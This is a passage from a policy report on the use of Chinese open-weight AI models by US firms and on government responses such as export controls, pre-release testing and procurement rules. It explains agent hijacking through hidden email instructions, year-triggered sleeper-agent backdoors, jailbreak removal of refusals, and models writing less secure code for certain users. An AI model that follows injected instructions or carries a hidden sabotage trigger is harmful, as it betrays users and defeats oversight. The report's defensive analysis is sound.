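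Ten weeks later, total traffic had reached 210 trillion tokens a week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens, or 53%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60%, which covers only American requests and includes open-weight models from any country.

### The House committees' evidence

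The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted AI developers, security executives, researchers and federal agencies, and received classified briefings.

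Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include their use.

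These numbers do not show how much Airbnb depends on Qwen. In a Reuters report relayed by the website Freedom Bunker (2026), the company said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". That could be true even if Qwen handles a large part of its customer support.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That threshold is low, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash said replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The number of Chinese models a company uses is therefore a poor measure of how heavily it depends on them.

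Lists of derivative models are incomplete because companies don't always disclose which model they built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers could have used a Chinese model every day without knowing it, so surveys could have missed that use too.

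Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had bought Anysphere in August, so there was also a commercial reason to phase out the Chinese models.

The committees concluded that companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely across the US economy, mainly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading model-sharing site over the previous year. The committees chose the three companies as known or likely users and describe the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases don't show how common such use is. The evidence for wide use is therefore mainly download and routing data.

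The committees warn about dependence, reporting that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would stop a company from running weights it already has under an earlier licence. But the company would lose access to later versions, which matters more if its rivals can use them.

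### Risks to users and to other people

A company that uses an open-weight model might lose data, receive faulty code or give customers biased answers. The risk to other people is that an attacker will use the model against them. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This helps attackers but does not make a company's unaltered copy less safe for its customers.

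The remedies differ too. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, its guests would no longer face Qwen's weaknesses, but hackers could still download the model. The two risks overlap when someone hijacks a company's agent and uses it to attack others.

Some risks to users depend on where the model runs. A company that uses a Chinese developer's online service may send its customers' data to China, but the developer receives nothing if the company runs the weights on isolated servers in the United States. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes the China technology expert Samm Sacks, who argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server. She is right about data sent to the developer, but moving a model to an American server does not change its political bias or make it harder to hijack.

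### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek appears to be the first official study of both the adoption and security of a foreign developer's models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's notice of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, concludes that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

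The main security test for users concerned agent hijacking. Suppose an agent's owner asks it to summarise some emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to send the owner's password to a stranger. The model receives both instructions as text and may follow the hidden one. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. A company would also need the underlying rates to judge the danger. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and even 5% would be too high for an agent that can make payments.

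CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the US models did. This matters much more to a school or news service than to a company that uses a model to sort delivery complaints.

GPT-5-mini was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek's price per token is low, but a model that needs many more tokens to finish a task can cost more overall. The price comparison in Uren's commentary doesn't account for this, since it covers tokens and not completed tasks.

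CAISI measured adoption partly through downloads of DeepSeek's models, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek could grow this fast and still trail US developers in total use. The figure also has all the faults of download counts, and it does not measure how many people had deployed agents that outsiders could hijack.

Comparing DeepSeek with "US models" also encourages readers to treat nationality as the cause of the weaknesses. Three models from one company cannot represent those of Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's models may have been easier to hijack because the company did less security training, and the same weakness would be just as serious in an American model. Censorship is more closely tied to nationality, because Chinese law restricts what public AI services may say. Grouping hijacking and censorship together as "shortcomings and risks" makes it harder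 for a company to identify which problem affects its work.

### What later models have changed

The cost finding no longer holds for at least one later pair of models, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks that CAISI compared in 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also resisted public jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. However, that result is weak evidence about hijacking, in which the malicious instructions come from an outsider instead of the user. A model that refuses a user's request for malware could still follow an outsider's instructions to forward a customer's emails.

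Leading US models still perform better than Chinese ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's main index in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The finding on adoption is less certain. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts in adoption. DeepSeek alone could have trailed all US developers in 2025 even as Chinese developers together were catching up.

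Companies can't assume that the 12-fold hijacking ratio holds for current models. CAISI would have to repeat the test on the versions that companies now use, with the same tools and permissions. An update on censorship is also overdue. Khanna complained in August 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing such findings.

### Why testing can miss a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular input, called a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

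Random testing rarely finds such triggers. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of ordinary requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a trigger occurs once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of finding it. A tester would need to run about three million tests to have a 95% chance. In an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does, the trigger would occur about once every 12 days.

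A deliberate trigger is harder still to find, because its author can choose a phrase that no ordinary customer would type. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> five-token phrases, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. Testers also cannot find the trigger by reading the model's weights the way they would read program code. Methods that examine a model's internal activity may find some backdoors, but a clean result does not prove that none exist.

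Testers do better when they have a specific suspicion. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A developer might have planted this behaviour, or it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics. Either way, a tester can give the model the same programming task with and without the political reference. If 20% of programs normally contain a serious flaw and the reference raises this to 27%, the tester would need about 570 programs written with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

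The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some risks in Chinese models. Uren calls this part of their report "handwavy" because any AI system could have problems that are hard to detect. His objection is fair for accidental flaws, but a buyer who thinks a particular government might order a company to plant a backdoor has a reason to treat that company's models differently. That reason comes from intelligence about the developer rather than from the model's test results.

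### What users can check

Companies can compare a downloaded file's cryptographic hash with the one the developer published to check whether anyone has altered the weights. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The check cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer added before calculating the hash.

Some older model file formats can run hidden commands on a computer as it loads the model, while safer ones store only the weights and a description of them. Uren reports that DoorDash accepts only secure formats and checks file hashes. It also treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping safeguards.

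Restricting what an agent can access and do does more than the other precautions to limit the damage from hijacking. A company can block the agent's internet access, give it only the records it needs, and require a person to approve payments or messages to new recipients. The agent may still follow a malicious instruction, but it can do less damage. Code from the model should go through the same security checks as code from a stranger. These precautions work just as well for closed models. A company that runs its own model, however, can also record all of the model's activity and keep using a tested version for as long as it likes.

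A company that buys a finished product can do much less, because it may not know which model the product contains. It can ask the supplier for the name and version of the base model, a record of later training and the results of hijacking tests. The company cannot tell whether a newly discovered weakness affects the product without the name of the base model.

### Data that only a public body could collect

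No company has data on the whole market. OpenRouter records only its own traffic, Hugging Face records only its own downloads, and each cloud company knows only what its customers run on its servers. A public body could ask all the hosting companies for monthly totals of tokens and business customers for each base model. It would have to avoid counting requests twice, since routing services forward requests to the same hosts.

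A standards body could survey randomly chosen firms to measure the use of open-weight models on private servers. If 20% of 2,000 firms said they ran one, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points, provided the firms that answered resembled those that did not. The body should also ask which models suppliers have built into their products and how many tasks each model handles.

The most valuable step would be to combine usage data with reports of security failures. NIST AI 800-4 touches on this need in its calls for field studies and incident monitoring. Suppose companies report 12 hijackings of agents built on one model and three of agents built on another. If the first model handles ten times as many tasks, its hijacking rate is less than half that of the second, despite the higher count. No single company has both the task counts and the hijacking reports for its competitors'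 customers.

The public body would not need anyone's prompts, which can contain medical records, trade secrets and private conversations. Monthly totals are much less sensitive, but they can still expose a company's strategy, and in a small industry they may identify the only firm that uses a certain model. The body could publish figures only for groups of several firms and delete each firm's reports after a fixed period. Counting people who run models on their home computers would require far more intrusive monitoring, so their number would have to be estimated from a voluntary survey.

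Firms will also answer less honestly if they expect punishment. The House committees asked companies why they chose their models and requested their communications with Chinese providers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Reuters reported in November that Treasury and White House officials had discussed making firms disclose their use of Chinese models as part of a "name and shame" campaign. A firm facing that prospect might stop using the models, or it might stop looking closely at what its suppliers use.

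The Census Bureau may therefore be better placed than NIST's AI testing centre to run the survey. Both belong to the Commerce Department, which also enforces trade restrictions on Chinese technology, but US law lets the Census Bureau use a firm's answers only for statistics. The testing centre could help write the questions and work from the combined results without seeing any individual firm's answers.

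## What governments can do about open weights and distillation

Governments have the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. Afterwards they can regulate hosting companies, change their own purchasing and help defenders, but they cannot recall the copies. In 2026 the United States relied on a voluntary testing programme that did not cover open-weight models. The EU exempts open models from some duties unless they are among the most capable, and China proposed licences for exporting the weights of its best models.

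| Point of action | Who could enforce it | Main cost | How it fails | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the teacher model | The model's developer, or export and sanctions authorities | Checks and lost access for honest customers | Distillers use resold accounts or another teacher | Yes, but distillers keep the answers they have |
| Testing before release | A testing body, if developers agree or a law requires it | Delay | Developers decline, or the test misses a danger | Yes, until the developer publishes the weights |
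| Conditions on release | A regulator with power over the developer | Fewer or weaker open models | Developers stay under the threshold or work abroad | It can change the rule but not recall a model |
| Hosting and distribution | Governments of the countries where hosts operate | Lawful users lose cheap access | People share copies privately or through foreign sites | Yes |
| Use by government and critical firms | Purchasing agencies and sector regulators | Higher prices and the work of switching | Suppliers hide the base model, and attackers ignore the rule | Yes |
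| Defences | Software makers, infrastructure operators, DNA suppliers | Staff and equipment | Organisations adopt them slowly | Rarely necessary |

### Access to the teacher model

The developer of a closed model can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their requests, hiding the model's reasoning and banning suspicious accounts. A distiller can spread its requests over several companies, so each company may see only part of the campaign. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the leading US laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. But companies could also use a shared blacklist to shut out ordinary competitors.

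A government can also restrict access directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide. Anthropic later restored them after working with the government on their security, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government could stop access quickly and allow it again, but the licence requirement also led to every American customer losing access.

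Blocking one teacher model does little to stop distillation if the distiller can switch to another of similar ability. Open-weight teachers are impossible to block, and a company that has already collected millions of answers can keep training on those answers.

Sanctions would punish distillation instead of preventing it. They could bar Americans from doing business with a named company, which would hurt Z.ai because it sells its models through Amazon Web Services. A company with few American customers would lose much less, and people who had already downloaded its weights could keep using them. In October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described US sanctions on the Chinese AI industry as "potential".

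Congress also has a distillation bill, H.R. 8283. Any such law has to distinguish forbidden copying from lawful work that looks similar, and set a standard of proof. In their September advisory, the US agencies accused six companies without publishing the records behind their claims, and an open court would require more evidence than that.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) says the House committees' November report recommends both tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The two measures address different parts of the problem, since chip controls limit how much a company can do with a teacher model's answers. Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers worldwide now adapt and improve open-weight models.

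### Testing before release in the United States

President Trump signed the executive order behind the US testing framework on 2 June 2026. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) and Mitchell's same-day report, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), both give that date. A later article by Mitchell gives 3 June, which appears to be a mistake.

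Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of the text. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the May draft with the order he later signed. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

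The agencies had 60 days to develop the order's classified cyber test and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the NSA's director makes the final decision about each model. Developers choose whether to take part. Tech Policy Press notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Some officials had, however, compared an earlier plan to the US system for approving medicines.

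A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials showed it to companies the next day but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders know about the terms mainly from leaks. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

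The August framework left out open-weight models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. But on 5 August Mitchell reported that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models later. A week later WIRED reported a plan to add them once they match the most advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of the WIRED report, says the change was due within months but that the White House had not published a new text, a threshold or a list of models.

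The administration's later steps do not extend the testing programme to open-weight models. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new interagency group, announced on 4 October, that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

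### What adding open-weight models would change

The effect of the reported plan depends on whether "the frontier" is a fixed level or a moving one. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July 2026, and UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds and the threshold stays at GPT-5.6's level, an open-weight model could qualify between November 2026 and February 2027. If the threshold rises with each new closed model, open-weight models that stay a few months behind will never qualify, however dangerous they become.

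A voluntary programme would also miss most of the leading open-weight models. Chinese developers could decline to take part, and would have little reason to give an unreleased model to a process led by the NSA. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* presents the August decision as a reprieve for them, but the change would matter more to US companies that publish weights, such as OpenAI and Nvidia.

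Governments can sometimes test a foreign model without the developer's help before its weights are public. Moonshot's release schedule gave evaluators up to 11 days with Kimi K3 and up to 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is long enough to run a few cyber tests and warn defenders, but a Western government cannot make Moonshot delay the release if the results are bad.

If companies delay every leading closed model by the 30 days while open-weight developers release theirs immediately, the measured lag between closed and open-weight models could shrink by as much as a month, even though neither group has changed its rate of progress.

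National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection applies to rules that name a particular test or score. A law could instead require developers to give a testing body access to their models before release and let that body choose the tests, as the EU does for the most capable models.

The government can put pressure on companies even without such a law. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists federal contracts, research funding and export controls among the ways it can do so. The article warns that a secret process favours large companies, which already have security teams and contacts in government. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would classify models and how developers could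 appeal.

### Conditions on release in the EU

The EU's AI Act encourages open release by exempting open-source developers from the technical documentation it requires of others, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A developer that requires large customers to negotiate a separate licence, as some Chinese companies now do, would probably lose the exemption.

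The exemption ends at the act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At least some Chinese open-weight models are therefore probably not exempt.

This approach costs small developers little, but a capable model that a developer trained cheaply can remain exempt until the Commission designates it.

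*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more gradual system in which a developer's safety evidence determines how open a model may be. A developer might start with a hosted service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only after further tests. The developer can reverse every step except publication. But the researchers' copies could leak, and a developer has less reason to wait if a competitor has already published a similar model.

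### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The authorities allowed a month for comments, and Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft on 17 November. However, a requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately.

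As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a company would need a licence to export a model's weights or its important unpublished technology if the model meets any of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It is among the world's leading models, which the draft defines as a place in the top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

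No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition. Four, including Kimi K3, meet the second. The third is the vaguest, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and rankings often differ. The Straits Times reports a further condition, that the model must have been trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. If that is right, the rule would cover fewer models.

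The outright bans concern more sensitive technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, lists models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding security flaws. Almost any good programming model can write malicious code, so the malicious-code ban could stop most leading open-weight releases if officials read it broadly, or affect only specialised hacking tools if they read it narrowly.

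*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), describes a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Earlier signs included a July Reuters report, cited in the paper, that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included barring public release.

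But the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and provides for simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. If officials grant those licences routinely, developers could keep publishing much as before. The proposal therefore suggests that Beijing wants the power to stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing has decided to end open release.

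The thresholds are also easy to work around. A company can stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, and a company with a larger model almost ready has a reason to publish it before the rule takes effect. But Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, so it would have to scale back its plans to stay under the limit.

Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba recently cut their models' hacking abilities or withheld weights, but the draft may not have caused all of this restraint. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, which is little time to retrain a leading model, so it probably began the work earlier. The companies may have expected the rules or worried about misuse themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be enough to do harm.

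China can enforce these rules much more easily than the United States or the European Union could, because most of the leading open-weight developers are in China. Chinese controls could slow the spread of the best open-weight models more than any American or European measure now planned. But they would serve Chinese interests, and the government could relax them whenever it wanted cheap Chinese models to win more users abroad.

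### Hosting and distribution

Many people download open-weight models from a few large sites or pay a cloud company to run them. A government could require these sites and cloud companies to remove a dangerous model, verify customers or watch for misuse. The US government would need new powers to do this, since its export rules generally do not cover published software and technology.

A removal order could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Judges might treat weights differently because people cannot read them the way they read code, but courts would probably take years to settle the question.

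Removing open weights works only if it happens very early. If everyone who had a copy of a one-terabyte model kept passing it on over a one-gigabit connection, a single copy would become more than 1,000 within a day. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* notes that Qwen and DeepSeek weights are already on millions of servers and hard drives around the world.

Monitoring hosted models is more promising than trying to erase them, but it is less useful for smaller models, which more people can run at home. It would also reduce privacy, because hosts would have to inspect requests that may contain confidential business or medical information.

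Restrictions would also affect countries that use open weights to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A European hospital might lose access to corrected versions of its model if the main hosting sites were in the United States and had to remove them.

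### Use by government and critical firms

Governments can refuse to buy products that contain certain models, and regulators can set similar rules for banks, power companies and telecoms firms. These rules protect the organisations that follow them but do nothing to stop attackers.

Some evidence suggests that government users face a particular risk. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 study by the contractor Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese programming models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. For one of them, Qwen3-Coder, the vulnerability score was 130% higher. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

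An agency could run the same comparison with its own name before buying a model, and reject any model whose code became less secure. This test would treat all suppliers alike, so it would also catch an American model with the same fault. It would be fairer than a rule against all open-weight models, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 evaluation.

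Tests cannot rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so a government might still exclude models from a hostile country in the few places where sabotage would be disastrous, such as the control systems of a power grid. Even the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which opposes restrictions on open models, accepts that using Chinese models in certain infrastructure may deserve discussion.

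Such a rule is easy to reverse, although organisations would pay to switch models and the replacement would often cost more. The rule fails unless suppliers must disclose their base models. The choice is harder for European governments. The think tank Centre for Future Generations warns that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models to escape American suppliers would only replace one dependency with another.

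### Defences that work whoever has the model

Some measures reduce the harm from a dangerous model without controlling who has it. Software makers can repair flaws, companies can replace old passwords and keys, and DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences. These defences also work against stolen models and human attackers.

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, they could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. How much the lag helps defenders depends on how fast they make the repairs, as an invented example illustrates:

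| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Flaws left after four months | Flaws left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

Here, tripling the rate of repair does more than adding three months to the lag. A government that can do little to delay foreign releases may therefore get more from paying for repairs in hospitals and water companies, which often have old equipment and few security staff.

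In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States prepare in seven areas, including resilience, for AI that automates its own research. They favour policies that cost little even if the danger never appears and that do not slow the use of existing AI. Most of the defences above meet both conditions. Slow and uneven adoption weakens these defences, because an attacker can look for an organisation that has not made the repair or a DNA supplier that does not check.

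### The case for restricting release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The argument for including open-weight models is that their release is permanent, so a review can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

Xataka objects that similar rules for open and closed models would affect them differently. The owner of a closed model can certify its safety because it controls every copy, while anyone can strip the safeguards from an open one. Anthropic would gain commercially from such rules. However, if the danger comes from altered copies, stricter treatment of open weights also reflects a real difference in risk.

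The best argument against restriction comes from R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which asks whether limiting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. If American developers had to withhold their weights while Chinese developers published theirs, attackers would use the Chinese models and law-abiding American users would have fewer choices. China's draft weakens this argument somewhat, because both governments might now have reasons to limit the most dangerous releases. The argument remains strong as long as Beijing licenses open releases automatically.

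Restricting open weights would also do little about military competition. Anthropic argues that an authoritarian state's models pose this danger whether or not their weights are open, since the most dangerous model could be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Limits on chips and distillation address the danger more directly than limits on publishing weights.

### The case for American open models

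Others want the government to help American developers compete. Hedlin (2026) says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developing safer open-weight models should be a national priority, because otherwise the United States will leave this work to China. Uren likewise thinks American firms will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

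Licences are part of the problem. Among open-weight releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Governments could subsidise computing or model maintenance. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes requiring laboratories that want the antitrust safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

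Under this plan, an American model must be good enough to win users from Chinese ones, but not so capable that publishing it adds serious danger. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range between these limits may be narrow. If Chinese open-weight models keep improving, American models will have to be more capable to compete, and the government could be paying companies to publish models that the evaluators would otherwise have held back.

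Publishing American weights would also undercut the effort against distillation. Anyone could distill the model without creating a fraudulent account, and its developer could not block them. The Manhattan Institute says fear of distillation is one reason the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models. An older model would be less useful for distillation, but it would also attract fewer users.

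Congress is also considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. If that bill or H.R. 8283 is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

### The case for leaving release free

The Cato Institute considers the loss of innovation and liberty a greater risk at present than the security risk of open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open-weight systems in the US would favour companies with closed models and give other countries the lead in open ones. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Nvidia sells chips used to run these models, so it benefits when more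 people run them.

Brookings also says open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. The good hijacking results for gpt-oss support this for a model's own users, but they do not address misuse, because an attacker can retrain the same model to remove its safeguards. The comparison with open-source software has a similar limit. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, users can protect themselves by installing the repaired version, but an attacker who wants a dangerous model will keep the old one.

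Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI* reports that a 2024 review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. Supporters of free release can cite this finding. The best reply is that models have changed since then, and by mid-2026 an open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. That makes the 2024 finding a weaker guide to current models, but it does not show how much harm a restriction would prevent while attackers can use other models.

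## When to gather more evidence and when to act

Testing an open-weight model before its release is usually worth a short delay, because a government can lift a mistaken delay but nobody can recall the weights. The delay is useful only if the test reveals something and someone can act on the result in time. By late 2026 the United States could measure open-weight models much better than in 2024, but it had not said publicly which results would lead it to act.

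### The 2024 plan to collect, evaluate and act

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how the government should treat open weights, and received 332 comments. That July, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

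NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. To collect evidence, the government should especially test closed models that are more capable than any open-weight one, since they give an early indication of what open-weight models will be able to do next. It should also track the lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway". If it needs to act, it can restrict the model or block a later step on the way to harm, such as the purchase of dangerous materials.

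The report gives an invented example of how a threshold might work for weapons. The two indicators are how much education someone needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If the model helps only people with a relevant doctorate, and the materials are heavily regulated, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government considers restricting either the model or the materials. If an average person could build it with heavily regulated materials, restricting the model is the only option listed.

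Writing down the responses in advance makes it harder for officials to change the criteria for acting later. But the agency in charge "may or may not" recommend the listed response, so crossing a threshold doesn't oblige anyone to act. The first indicator also requires evidence of human uplift, and the one randomised trial of laboratory novices was too small to rule out a large effect.

| What NTIA recommended | What had happened by late 2026 |
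|---|---|
| Measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones | The US and UK testing bodies published estimates |
| Test leading closed models as an early warning | Tests took place with the companies' consent |
| Require audits and disclosure where appropriate | President Trump revoked the 2023 order that made companies share safety test results |
| Set indicators, thresholds and responses for each risk | Agencies developed a classified threshold for cyber abilities, in a framework that left out open-weight models |
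| Build the government's capacity | The US testing centre's regular budget was still $10 million a year |
| Act when a model crosses a threshold | The government restricted access to some closed models |

The government made the most progress on measurement and the least on deciding what to do with the results. One reason is that on his first day back in office, Trump scrapped the Biden order that had commissioned the report (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). Trump's June 2026 order revived the idea of a threshold for cyber abilities, but the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

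NTIA had foreseen part of the problem. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and warned that evidence of a model's dangers might appear only after its release.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt a measure that proves useless or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma."

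By the time researchers published the results of the laboratory trial, developers had released much stronger models than the ones used in it. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would probably take longer, so its models would be even further out of date. More research can therefore improve the evidence about old models without settling what to do about a new one.

### How much evidence a rule needs

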